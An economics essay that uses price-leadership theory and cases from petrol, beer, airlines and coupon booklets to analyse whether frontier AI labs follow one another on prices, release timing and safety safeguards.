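# Price leadership among frontier AI labs in release timing and safety standards

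## Frontier labs as an oligopoly, and what they announce

Price leadership is a pattern in which one firm changes its price first and rivals regularly follow. Economists have described it in industries with few sellers, such as steel and cigarettes, and it needs no agreement between the firms. Rivals may follow because the leader is too large to defy, because its price changes reveal information about costs or demand, or because following lets all of them compete less. Few companies build the most capable AI models, and they announce most of their important moves in public. They may also follow one another on when to release a model and what protections to include, which matter more for safety than price does.

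### The firms at the frontier

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models whose capabilities are at or near the highest of their time. In December 2026, three companies clearly qualify: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, which makes Gemini. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* counts only "a handful" of builders of the most powerful systems.

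The labs' order depends on the measure. On October 27 the independent tester Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 58 points on its composite index and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57. Those two companies held the top five places, and the best Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had 50. Epoch AI combines many tests into a separate index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Argon's 166 on that index was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. The November 11 issue (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record 174 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous high of 169. Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) named Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's newest model as the top two.

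Ordinary users would rank them differently. Arena is a site where people vote between anonymous answers. In the week of November 16 to 22, Google held the top three places there, Meta was fourth, and Fable 5.2 was seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the site's weekly results. These votes measure taste more than the limits of ability, so the tests are the better guide to who is at the frontier, but a lab worried about losing customers will look at both.

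The boundary between the three leaders and other developers is unclear. The analyst Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, judged Muse Wonder, released in October, to be Meta's first frontier model. SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI, which sells the Grok models, is gaining customers quickly. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found from the payments company Ramp's spending records that 6.3% of Ramp's business customers paid SpaceXAI in October, up 2.2 percentage points in a month, compared with 44.8% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI. Chinese developers are further behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points below the leader in Artificial Analysis's October ranking. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they can limit what the leaders charge without matching the leaders' models.

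Money is more concentrated than talent. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending, finds that Anthropic receives 55% of what companies pay for direct programming access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Competition authorities measure concentration by adding the squares of market shares, which here gives about 4,070. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The figure should be discounted somewhat, because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and the count leaves out some of Google's sales. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) points out that Google sells much of its AI inside its office software and cloud services, which the count misses. Even after a generous correction for Google, the market would have very few large sellers.

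Entry is expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, against $433 million in all of 2023. Pejic considers access to capital the main barrier now, and sees OpenAI as already dropping out of the contest, with heavier losses than Anthropic and quarterly revenue of $10 billion to Anthropic's $17 billion. That forecast rests on finances, and OpenAI's models were still at the top of the tests when Pejic made it. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats the market's structure as unsettled and sketches four possible futures. A few giants keep the market in the two where capital barriers stay high, while in the two where barriers fall, many more firms can reach the frontier or the frontier splits into niches. The oligopoly of 2026 may therefore not last.

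### Why each lab watches the others

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each firm's best move depends on what it expects the others to do. A lab with two serious rivals can't ignore them the way a wheat farmer can ignore the neighbours, since no single farm affects the price of wheat.

June 2026 offers a clean case. OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts to win customers from Anthropic, according to Reuters' *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Bonggolto (2026), in *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude*, drew a further detail from the same report: OpenAI was thinking of moving before Anthropic made a similar cut. Economists call this pre-emption, moving earlier than one otherwise would in order to be ahead of a rival. Anthropic had not yet cut anything.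 OpenAI's expectation was enough. (Both accounts rest on one newspaper's unnamed sources.)

Suppose two labs have no running costs, and each sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Each earns p × (12 − 2p + r), which is highest when p = 3 + r/4. If both labs price this way, they settle at 4 and earn 32 each. If both charged 6, they would earn 36 each, but that price wouldn't hold by itself, because a lab whose rival charges 6 does best at 4.5, where it earns 40.5 and its rival earns 27.

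By the same arithmetic, when one lab raises its price from 4 to 6, the other's most profitable price rises from 4 to 4.5, even if the labs have no understanding between them and neither considers the future. The second lab therefore follows part of the way out of self-interest. If it matched the full increase to 6, it would earn less today than at 4.5, so it would need a reason to expect something in return.

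### What the labs tell each other in public

A safeguard is a measure that limits harm from a model, such as a filter that makes the model refuse certain requests, a limit on who gets access, a security control that protects the model from theft, or a test that the model must pass before release. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which safeguards apply at which level of model capability. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. Under these policies, if testing finds that a model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, for example, the lab must have specified protections in place before deploying it. A rival who reads a framework learns what the lab does now and what it intends to do with future models.

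Frameworks are one of several channels labs use for announcements. The most precise is the launch post that accompanies a new model. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, could use these posts to assemble a dated record of that summer's releases with each price to the cent, and a competitor can do the same on the morning of the launch. A major model usually also comes with a system card, a long technical document on the tests the lab ran, the failures it found and the safeguards it chose. Executives also write essays, give interviews and post on social media, and their statements include the public calls of autumn 2026 to slow development.

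The labs also reveal some information less deliberately. Epoch AI archives Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements every day, so anyone can see roughly where the two are hiring. People inside the companies talk to reporters, as they did in June. Anthropic's stock market listing also made its accounts public.

These channels differ in how far they commit the lab. Customers can accept a price in a launch post at once, and reversing it quickly would embarrass the lab. An executive's remark that the industry ought to be careful may be cheap talk, a statement that binds nobody and that the speaker gives up nothing by making. Frameworks fall somewhere between, because a lab can rewrite its own policy, but everyone who read the old version can see the change.

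### Release dates and safeguards in place of price

The labs' ordinary prices in 2026 give some evidence of competition. Woolf recorded that on July 30 OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens of input (tokens are the word fragments labs bill by). On September 22 Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other, which *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported as part of a price war. In the Chinese financial press, 董's *同日推出"廉价模型"，OpenAI和Anthropic开打"价格战"* reported that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost about 40% less to use than its predecessor and that OpenAI's new Sol and Luna models were priced 50% below the previous series.

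It isn't clear that either lab was following the other, though. A few hours is too short to build and price a model in response. Each may have expected the other's launch, or both may have responded to a common shock, an outside event that affects all firms at once and can make it look as if one is following another. 董 named one possible shock, the Chinese open-weight models that were taking business from both labs. The July price cut also fits that explanation. On OpenAI's own chart, which Woolf reproduced, Luna at its old price would have been a worse value than a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

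Price alone is a poor measure of safety, but the release date and the strength of safeguards can take the place of price in the analysis. A lab that holds back a finished model for more testing gives up sales in the meantime, much as a firm with a higher price gives up customers. A strict filter also costs the lab sales, because it turns away some paying users with harmless requests.

| First lab's move | Equivalent in price | What a matching rival is doing |
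|---|---|---|
| Delays a release | Price rise | Restraining competition |
| Tightens a safeguard | Price rise | Restraining competition |
| Releases early | Price cut | Competing |
| Relaxes a safeguard | Price cut | Competing |

Under this translation, a burst of launches in the same week is a sign of rivalry, even when one lab visibly went first and the others hurried after it. Two labs that tighten access to their models in the same month may be holding back together, but they may also have found the same danger in their own tests, or one may have learned of it from the other's system card. The second lab may also have had less to lose from caution once its rival had become cautious, like the follower in the example who went from 4 to 4.5. One lab following another, whether in launching models or in restricting access to them, is therefore not by itself evidence of coordination.

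In the price example, a rival's higher price always makes a higher price more attractive. A rival's delayed release, however, can encourage a lab either to wait or to launch. The lab would lose fewer customers by waiting, but a launch before the rival's would get all the attention. Which effect is stronger probably varies from one launch to the next.

### Where the analogy strains

Safeguards are harder for outsiders to observe than prices. Outsiders can read a lab's safety framework and test what its model refuses, but they can't easily see how well the lab protects the model against theft or how long staff spent on testing. A lab can therefore match a rival's standard on paper and fall short of it in practice, and the rival may not find out for months. Delays are also hard to observe, because unless a lab has named a release date or later says that it waited, outsiders can't tell a postponed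 launch from one that was never ready.

The products also differ, which makes it hard to say when one lab has matched another. In the October ranking by Artificial Analysis, Opus 5.5 led three of the nine tests, and five other models shared the remaining six. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A lab whose model is strong at hacking may need a filter that a rival with a model weaker at hacking does not, so two labs with the same safeguards could differ in how cautious they are.

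Labs also lose their leads quickly. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year from March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. At that pace, a lab that delays a release by three months can lose its whole lead. Being the first to delay is therefore riskier than being the first to raise a price. A steelmaker that raised its price and found that no rivals followed could lower it again the next week and lose little, but a lab can't recover the months it spent waiting.

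The last difference matters most for judging restraint. When firms hold prices up together, their customers lose, normally more than the firms gain, which is why competition law is hostile to it. But much of the harm from a weak safeguard falls on people who never bought the product. Bogaart and colleagues described a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working from security fixes that had not yet reached users. In a real attack, the victims would be among Firefox's more than 200 million users, few of whom have any dealings with Z.ai.

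A delay or a strict filter can therefore leave customers worse off and still benefit the world overall, if the harm it prevents to outsiders is larger than what customers and the labs lose. But a delay that prevents little harm only keeps a useful tool from people who want it, and labs that learn to coordinate on safeguards might learn to coordinate on prices too. The leading labs can also prevent only so much harm. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months, so a hacking skill that the frontier labs withhold today may be free to download by the middle of next year.

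## Three kinds of price leadership and how to tell them apart

Economists classify price leadership by why other firms follow the leader. The kinds look alike to outsiders, but some may do customers no harm while others may harm them a great deal.

### Why followers follow

In dominant-firm leadership, the leader is so large that smaller rivals take its price as given. Suppose customers buy 120 − 2p units at price p, and the small firms together supply p units. That leaves 120 − 3p units for the large firm. If it has no running costs, it earns p × (120 − 3p), which is highest at a price of 20. At that price it sells 60 units and the small firms sell 20. A small firm has no reason to charge less, because it can already sell all it wants at 20, and it would lose its customers if it charged more. It therefore matches the leader's price without any threat or understanding between them. The small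 firms still keep the price down, since without them the large firm would charge 30.

*The History of the Static Equilibrium Dominant Firm Price Leadership Model* traces this idea to a seminar that Karl Forchheimer gave in 1906, and credits George Stigler with the 1940 textbook version. In that version, the leader knows exactly how much customers will buy. *Price Leadership with Incomplete Information* (Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, 1987) drops that assumption and lets the leader pay for better demand forecasts. The small firms copy the leader's price, so they benefit from the forecasts for free. A leader with a small market share has little reason to pay, because most of the benefit goes to its rivals. Past a certain share, however, a leader that grows by merger buys more information. A dominant leader may therefore also be the best-informed firm in its market.

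A firm can also lead through information alone. Stigler (1947), in *The Kinky Oligopoly Demand Curve and Rigid Prices*, called such a firm barometric, meaning that its rivals follow only as long as its prices reflect market conditions reasonably promptly. If it misjudges the market, they ignore it, and another firm may become the leader. *Barometric price leadership* (1997) derives this pattern from the cost of information. In its model, two firms can each pay to learn the state of the market before setting a price, and in the only equilibrium one pays and leads while the other follows without paying. This kind of leadership does customers little harm, since prices would have moved the same way without a leader, only more slowly or with more mistakes.

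Collusive leadership lets rivals compete less than each would choose to alone. It is a form of tacit collusion, meaning that the firms have no express agreement, but each holds back because it expects the others to do the same and to retaliate if it does not. Markham (1951), in *The Nature and Significance of Price Leadership*, wanted to distinguish leadership that replaces an agreement from harmless leadership. This had become urgent because Markham thought the US Supreme Court's 1946 decision against the tobacco companies might have made parallel pricing illegal even without an agreement.

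Rotemberg and Saloner (1990), in *Collusive Price Leadership*, modelled two colluding firms, one of which knows more about demand. The better-informed firm announces a price and the other matches it. The leader earns more because it picks the price that suits it best. If the gap in knowledge is wide enough, the other firm still prefers following to guessing. Rotemberg and Saloner also found that the follower can gain when prices rarely change, because a leader that must keep its price for a long time can't exploit every piece of private news. This is consistent with the stability of many prices set through price leadership. Since a colluding leader can also be better informed, proof that the leader knows more doesn't rule out collusion.

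Tacit understandings are also incomplete. In Harrington (2011), *A Theory of Tacit Collusion*, all firms know they should at least match a price increase, but they share no understanding of who should lead or how far to raise the price. The price settles below the best one for them that a full agreement could have sustained, so leadership is an imperfect substitute for a cartel.

### A worked example

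Two firms sell the same product and set their prices every week. This is what one firm earns in a week:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm prices high** | 15 | 6 |
| **Firm prices low** | 18 | 10 |

If both compete, each earns 10. Both would prefer 15, but each would earn 18 by undercutting a rival that prices high.

Suppose both firms already charge high prices, and if either undercuts the other, they compete permanently from then on. A firm earns 15 a week by keeping its price high. If it undercuts, it earns 18 this week and 10 in every later week. If it values next week's profit at a fraction d of this week's, keeping its price high is worth 15/(1 − d) and undercutting is worth 18 + 10d/(1 − d). Keeping its price high is at least as good when d is at least (18 − 15)/(18 − 10), or 0.375. Almost any business values next week's money at far more than that,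 so firms that watch each other weekly should find high prices easy to maintain.

Getting there is harder because one firm has to go first. The leader earns 6 a week until its rival follows and 15 a week afterwards, compared with 10 a week if neither moves. Over T weeks, with no discounting and a rival that follows after L weeks, leading is worthwhile if 6L + 15(T − L) > 10T, or L < 5T/9. Over nine weeks, the rival must therefore follow in less than five. But the rival earns 18 for every week it delays, so each firm would rather follow than lead.

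The lag between a leader's price change and its follower's can strain even an explicit cartel. Gerlach and Nguyen (2019) describe how Christie's introduced a new schedule of seller commissions and Sotheby's followed three weeks later, as the two auction houses had secretly agreed. During those three weeks, Sotheby's won a jewellery consignment worth nearly $10 million, and the head of Christie's began to fear a double-cross.

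An old theory held that no firm would take the risk at all. It supposed that firms expect rivals to match their price cuts but ignore their increases, which produces what economists call a "kinked" demand curve and should keep prices from changing. Smith (1948), in *Note on the Kinky Oligopoly Demand Curve*, wrote that Stigler tested the theory partly by collecting the price histories of particular oligopolies. Those histories contained many price increases that rivals matched.

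In the worked example, suppose the leader gives up after one week if nobody follows. A failed attempt then costs it 4. If the rival follows after a week, the leader still loses 4 in that first week but gains 5 in each of the remaining eight, or 40 in total. Trying is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 10%.

Norwegian petrol stations have behaved much like this. Tveito (2019), in *Coordination and price leadership in an unregulated environment*, used price records timed to the minute for nearly all the country's stations from 2004 to 2017. The largest chain raised prices every Monday, and the others followed within hours. For four years the chains also tried to add another increase later in the week, and 65% of those attempts failed. They kept trying because they had little to lose. Tveito estimated that a failed attempt lost the leader about 0.6% in market share,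 while a successful one raised its margin by 41% for the rest of the week.

### Learning to follow: petrol in Perth

Petrol prices in Perth, Western Australia, provide an unusually complete record of how price leadership begins. By law, every petrol station there must report its next day's price to the state government by 2 p.m. and then keep that price for 24 hours. A station that raises its price alone therefore can't reverse the increase until the next day. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) compared 15 years of these reports, about 1.6 million prices from 687 stations, with the daily wholesale price.

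Petrol prices in Perth move in cycles. They jump by six cents a litre or more, and then stations undercut each other a little every day until the next jump. A swing in the price of crude oil disrupted this cycle in 2008. In April 2009, BP, which was the largest chain and had about 22% of stations, restarted it by raising prices across its network every Wednesday, and the other chains followed on Thursdays.

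In August Caltex switched to Fridays and the others followed. BP kept to Wednesdays for four more months, charging 10 to 15% more than its rivals two days a week. In December it gave up and joined them, and without a leader the cycle became unstable.

During its recovery in March 2010, BP skipped one Wednesday increase and raised prices at 38 of its stations on Thursday instead. The next week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles raised prices on Thursday, while BP went back to leading on Wednesday with only some of its stations. About ten weeks later BP skipped Wednesday again, apparently to see whether its rivals still needed a lead. Woolworths and Coles still needed one, as they didn't raise prices that Thursday. BP resumed its lead and ran five more such tests, and in the next two both chains raised prices on Thursday without BP's lead. BP stopped leading in August 2012, more than three years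 after it had begun, and the Thursday increases continued.

Thursday had become a focal point, an outcome that rivals settle on without talking because it stands out. The size of the daily cuts between jumps had become one too, with the big chains increasingly cutting by exactly two cents. Together these habits gave BP control over margins, since a higher starting price on Thursday meant a higher price all week. Between March 2010 and July 2012, BP raised its Wednesday margin from 14.2 to 17 cents a litre, and in at least nine weeks out of ten each big rival's typical Thursday price equalled the price BP had posted the day before.

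The average margin across the market rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents after. Part of that increase was national. Byrne and de Roos compared Perth with other Australian cities and put its own increase at between 19% and 64%, depending on the years and weeks they counted. Even 19% is large for a change that needed no merger and no new cost.

They could not rule out phone calls between the companies. But the gradual pace is evidence against a secret deal, because firms that could talk would hardly have needed three years and repeated tests. A common shock is also an unlikely explanation, because wholesale costs did not predict the weeks in which BP ran its tests. Perth's fuel market was more transparent than most industries, since a reporting law let each chain see every rival's price a day ahead.

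Norway had no such law, and Tveito found that the synchronised Monday increases there probably had no immediate effect on margins, even though every chain followed the leader every week. An acquisition later created a clear second-largest chain, which began to lead another increase every Thursday. The failures then stopped, and margins rose by 8 to 18%.

### How far a leader can go: American beer

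The US Justice Department alleged in 2013 that Anheuser-Busch, which makes Budweiser, usually announced its yearly price increase first, in late summer, and that MillerCoors, another leading American brewer, largely followed. The department quoted an internal document saying the pricing plan should be "Simple – so competitors can understand the plan".

*Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (Miller, Sheu and Weinberg, 2021) estimated how much this was worth, using supermarket scanner data on 13 brands in 37 regions, mainly from 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2011. In its model, the leader proposes an amount to add to the price that ordinary competition would produce. The leader wants a large increase, but it can raise the price only until the most reluctant follower would earn more by undercutting.

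That follower in 2007 was Coors. Following raised its profits about 25% above the competitive level, and undercutting would have raised them about 35% above it in the short run. The formula from the worked example gives (35 − 25)/35, or about 0.29, as the smallest weight on future profit at which Coors would keep following. Miller and colleagues estimated the weight at 0.26, which seems low for companies looking a year ahead. They suggest that punishment may have been slow or brief, or that the leader held back for fear of the antitrust authorities or of accidentally starting a price war.

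The estimated addition was $1.20 per 12-pack in 2007. Miller and Coors combined their US businesses in 2008, which removed the most reluctant follower. By 2010 the estimated addition had risen to $1.80 on a 12-pack that sold for about $10. Brewers' profits were 17% above the competitive level in 2007 and 22% above in 2010. For every extra dollar of profit, drinkers lost about $1.60 in 2007 and $1.80 in 2010.

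These figures depend on the model more than the Perth results do. Miller and colleagues assumed that the brewers were following a leader, and they assumed which brewers took part. To work out the size of the addition, they also assumed that Anheuser-Busch's costs moved in step with those of the importers Modelo and Heineken. But ordinary competition explains the prices poorly. For it to fit, Anheuser-Busch's costs would have had to rise about 66 cents per 12-pack more than the importers' costs after the Miller-Coors deal, and Miller and colleagues found no sign of this.

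### Five tests

The petrol and beer cases suggest five things to check when rivals' prices move together: who leads, how long the others take to follow, what happens when nobody follows, how prices respond to costs, and whether margins change.

| Test | Dominant-firm | Barometric | Collusive | Common shock | Plain rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | The largest firm | The best-informed firm, for as long as it stays right | Usually the same firm each time | No regular order | Whoever needs customers most |
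| Follow lag | Short | As long as rivals need to check the news | Short, because waiting costs the leader sales | Little or none | As fast as a rival can cut |
| A lead nobody follows | Rare, and small rivals can't undo it | The leader corrects its price | The leader retreats, then tries again | The firm had its own reason and keeps its price | A price cut stands and wins customers |
| Response to costs | Follows the leader's costs and demand | Close, in both directions | Increases without higher costs | Close, for all firms at once | Cuts can go deeper than costs fell |
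| Margins | High for the leader, but steady | Little change | Rise and stay up | Little lasting change | Fall |

The first test needs a measure of how far the leader is ahead, since even random price changes will produce a "most frequent leader". For Chilean petrol stations, Lemus and Luco (2020), in *Price Leadership and Uncertainty about Future Costs*, calculated how often each station in a local market was the first to change its price, as a share of all such first moves, and subtracted the second-highest share from the highest. If one station starts 55% of the changes and the next 25%, the market scores 30 points.

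Markets with high scores had higher margins and fewer stations undercutting the leader, which suggests collusive leadership. Their prices also adjusted faster when wholesale costs changed, as one would expect with a barometric leader. A good score on any one test isn't conclusive. Margins are the strongest evidence, because a common shock or ordinary rivalry can't easily explain a lasting rise that isn't due to costs, but outsiders often can't see margins.

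Failed leads are rare, but they help show why a firm raised its price. A firm that did so because its own costs rose has reason to keep the new price whatever its rivals do. BP's increases, however, made sense only if its rivals followed, and it eventually stopped raising prices on Wednesdays after they moved their increases to Fridays.

### The labs' subscription prices

OpenAI was the first of the three leading labs to sell a chatbot subscription at about $20 a month, and the first at about $200. The other two followed both times.

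| Price level | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $20 a month | ChatGPT Plus, $20, February 1, 2023 | Claude Pro, $20, September 7, 2023 (31 weeks later) | Gemini Advanced, $19.99, February 8, 2024 (53 weeks later) |
| About $200 a month | ChatGPT Pro, $200, December 5, 2024 | Claude Max, $100 or $200, April 9, 2025 (18 weeks later) | AI Ultra, $249.99, May 20, 2025 (24 weeks later) |

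In both rounds, one lab led and two followed, which looks like a pattern, though two rounds are very few. The lags are evidence against collusion. A leading model now stays on top for about three months, and over that period the leader in the worked example could wait only about seven weeks for a follower. Anthropic, the faster follower, took 18 weeks even in the second round. The example's numbers are invented, but no plausible change to them would make a 53-week lag attractive to a firm that is losing sales while it waits.

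OpenAI wasn't losing sales the way BP did when it raised the price of something rivals sold more cheaply next door. OpenAI was pricing a new product, and Anthropic and Google had nothing comparable on sale when ChatGPT Plus appeared, so their lags mostly measure how long they took to build a product and decide to charge for it.

The $20 price looks like a focal point set by a dominant firm. In early 2023 OpenAI had the only chatbot with a mass audience, and a newcomer that charged $30 would have had to explain why. Costs don't explain the price well. OpenAI cut its main model's price for developers from $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $2.50 for GPT-4o in autumn 2024, yet all three subscriptions still cost about $20 at the end of 2025.

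The labs kept adding stronger models and new features to their $20 subscriptions, so they were competing on what subscribers got for that price. A steady price can be a sign of collusion when costs fall, but this competition makes it weaker evidence. The margin on a subscription also depends on how heavily people use it, which the labs seldom disclose.

A barometric explanation fits better at the $200 level. Before December 2024, nobody knew whether many individuals would pay that much for a chatbot. OpenAI tried it with ChatGPT Pro, and in January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money on the plan because subscribers used it more than expected. Rivals could see, before setting their own terms, that there was demand but that serving it was expensive. Google charged $50 more than OpenAI and included cloud storage and YouTube Premium, while Anthropic offered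 a $100 option beside its $200 one. Firms trying to hold a common price would have copied OpenAI's more closely.

This arrangement was under strain by June 2026, when OpenAI was considering its pre-emptive price cuts. A collusive leader wants its rivals to match its price, but OpenAI apparently hoped to win customers before Anthropic responded.

### The labs' token prices

The per-token prices that developers pay are a better test, because the labs change them often and state them exactly. In July 2024 OpenAI released a small model, GPT-4o mini, at $0.15 per million input tokens. Within four weeks Google cut the input price of its own small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, from $0.35 to $0.075, half of what OpenAI charged. Google followed quickly, but a follower in a collusive arrangement could not have gone below $0.15.

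In November 2024 Anthropic raised its price instead, charging $1 per million input tokens for its new small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, four times the price of the previous Haiku. OpenAI and Google kept the prices of their small models unchanged, and about a month later Anthropic cut its price to $0.80. Among the labs' price changes, this is the closest to a lead that nobody followed. But Anthropic kept most of the increase, which suggests that it was mainly charging for a better model and had misjudged how much customers would pay.

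The 2026 price cuts also look like rivalry. OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by 80% in July, and Anthropic and OpenAI launched cheaper models on the same day in September. Pressure from Chinese open-weight models can explain both events without either lab having followed the other.

No lab has consistently led token prices. OpenAI moved first in July 2024 and July 2026, but Google went lower in between, and Anthropic tried raising prices alone. Falling costs probably account for much of the decline in prices, since newer chips and smaller models make each token cheaper to produce. Outsiders can't tell whether margins also shrank, because they don't know the labs' costs per token. The record shows no case of rivals matching and keeping a price increase that wasn't driven by higher costs, which is the pattern that revealed BP's role.

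## How public announcements can coordinate rivals

BP led Perth's petrol prices by raising its own first and losing sales until the others followed. It costs less for an executive to say on a conference call that the industry should charge more, and every rival can read the transcript the same day. Such remarks aren't binding, but rivals have sometimes changed course because of them.

### Why cheap talk can work

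If the two firms in the worked example competed for only one week, promises about price would not help them coordinate. Each firm wants its rival to price high whatever it plans to do itself, so a firm that meant to undercut would promise a high price as readily as a firm that meant to keep its word.

Talk can have more effect when the firms compete over many weeks, because either high or low prices can last if both firms expect them to. A public statement can change which pattern the firms expect, even though it doesn't change their profits under either one. Many prices in between can also last, so a statement that names one of them can make it a focal point.

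A statement can also reveal what a firm would do in a situation that hasn't arisen yet. *Collusion in Plain Sight* (Harrington, 2022) describes a case from 2008, when many US airlines had begun charging for the first checked bag. Delta and AirTran, which together carried 92% of the traffic at Atlanta's airport, had not. That October, an analyst asked AirTran's chief executive about a fee during a quarterly earnings call. He replied that AirTran had the programming ready but preferred to follow, because Delta had no such fee. He said AirTran would "strongly consider it" if Delta introduced one.

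Delta's analysts had estimated a 50% chance that AirTran would match a fee, which gave a mid-range forecast of a $46 million loss. After AirTran's call, a Delta executive raised the chance to 90%, and the forecast became slightly positive. Delta decided on the fee four days after the call and announced it, at $15, nine days later. AirTran announced the same fee a week after that, with the same starting date.

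If those two forecasts differ only in the probability that AirTran would match the fee, they imply that Delta expected to gain roughly $11.5 million if AirTran matched it and to lose roughly $104 million if it didn't. Delta therefore needed to be almost certain that AirTran would follow, and one answer to an analyst gave it that confidence. The courts nevertheless found for the airlines because each might have decided independently, but Harrington disagrees with the courts.

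Talk may matter most where firms can't see each other's conduct clearly. In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021) cite theoretical work in which cheap talk sustains collusion that would otherwise collapse under such conditions. Airlines, for instance, see each other's list prices but not what passengers paid. AI labs similarly have difficulty seeing each other's safeguards.

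### The Valassis earnings call

A company can also use a public statement to promise its rivals a reward and threaten them with a punishment. A clear example comes from the coupon booklets inside American newspapers. In the early 2000s, only two companies, Valassis and News America, sold space in them, and both charged $6 per thousand booklets for a full page.

In June 2001 Valassis raised its price to about $6.20 a page. News America kept its old price, and Valassis lost some of its market share. After eight months Valassis withdrew the increase. Competition then intensified, and by 2004 the price was below $5. Valassis had also publicly set a goal of winning half the market.

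On July 22, 2004, Valassis's chief executive, Alan Schultz, said on the company's earnings call that it would go back to charging $6, at least a fifth more than the going price. Valassis would stop trying to win half the market, but would cut prices as far as necessary to keep its current share. Schultz expected to see "concrete evidence" of its rival News America's intentions soon. If News America kept pursuing Valassis's customers, Valassis would return to its previous strategy.

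In 2001 News America saw only that a rival charged more, which it could treat as a chance to win customers. In 2004 it learned what price Valassis wanted, how the two would divide the customers, how Valassis would judge its answer, and what would happen if it refused. It also had some reason to believe Valassis, because US law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts. The Federal Trade Commission therefore thought the offer might have been more credible made on an earnings call than in private.

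The commission also argued that Valassis had told analysts things a company would not ordinarily disclose, and would not have done so unless it expected its only competitor to be listening. There was no evidence that News America accepted, so the case shows only an attempt at coordination. The commission ordered Valassis not to make such an attempt again. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Coordination and Public Statements Conference Call with Professor Joe Harrington* (2020), Harrington complains that orders like this carry no penalty, so a firm that tries risks little more than legal fees.

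### Harrington's three classes

Harrington sorts public announcements by what a firm says about its rivals' conduct.

In one class of announcement, a firm says how it will respond to its rivals. Valassis used one to offer to lead, and AirTran used one to offer to follow. Harrington treats such a statement as an invitation to collude if the firm's response depends on something a rival can predictably influence, and if competition would suffer once both firms acted on it. U-Haul's chief executive made a similar statement in February 2008, when he told analysts that the company was trying to act as a price leader in truck rental but would respond if it lost market share. He added that competitors had a hard time seeing what U-Haul was doing, because it set a separate price for each pair of origin and destination. A leader has more need to explain its prices when rivals can't easily read them.

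In another class of announcement, a firm recommends what rivals or the whole industry should do. In 2009 the chief executive of Smithfield Foods, the pork producer, said that his company had cut production by 13% and that somebody else now had to act. Praise and criticism can have the same effect. When Southwest planned to expand capacity by 7 to 8% in 2015, a United executive responded that the whole industry needed discipline. Recommendations seldom include an amount, so Harrington expects firms to respond with small cuts and to go further only when they see others cutting too. A Delta executive was more specific in 2008, saying that a 10% cut across the industry would put the industry in good shape.

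The remaining class consists of forecasts of what rivals will do. A firm's prediction that a price war will end can come true because rivals take it as an invitation. Harrington is suspicious of a forecast when three conditions hold together: the firm cites no convincing outside cause, such as rising costs; the predicted conduct would weaken competition; and no firm would gain from that conduct unless the others did the same. But he knows of no documented case in which a forecast started coordination. Forecasts may be better at confirming a plan. After Smithfield's appeals, for example, executives at two other pork producers predicted that supply would fall.

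Many of these examples come from plaintiffs' complaints, and Harrington has worked as an expert for plaintiffs in lawsuits over pork and chicken. The quotations are a matter of record, but establishing whether the rivals cut back because of these statements is harder and requires data on what the firms did afterwards.

### Airline talk and airline seats

Aryal and colleagues collected the earnings calls of 11 US airlines from late 2002 to the end of 2016 and marked each call in which executives said they would practise "capacity discipline", the industry's term for limiting the number of seats. They then compared the calls with the number of seats each airline offered on each route every month.

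When all the legacy carriers on a route (the older, larger airlines such as Delta and United) had talked about capacity discipline in the previous quarter, they offered 2.02% fewer seats there. That drop was more than half the average change in capacity on comparable routes without such talk, which was 3.67%. Fares also tended to be higher after such talk.

Aryal and colleagues found evidence against the innocent explanation that airlines foresaw weak demand, told their investors that they would cut back, and did so. If that were right, an airline should also have cut seats when it alone had talked of discipline, when it had talked of discipline and was the only airline on the route, and when all but one of the legacy carriers on the route had talked of it, but seats did not fall in any of these cases.

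The study also found that airlines that made no announcement did not cut seats, even when every legacy rival on the route had made one. This suggests that the airlines were not simply learning about demand from one another, since an airline doing so should have responded to its rivals' announcements even if it had made none itself.

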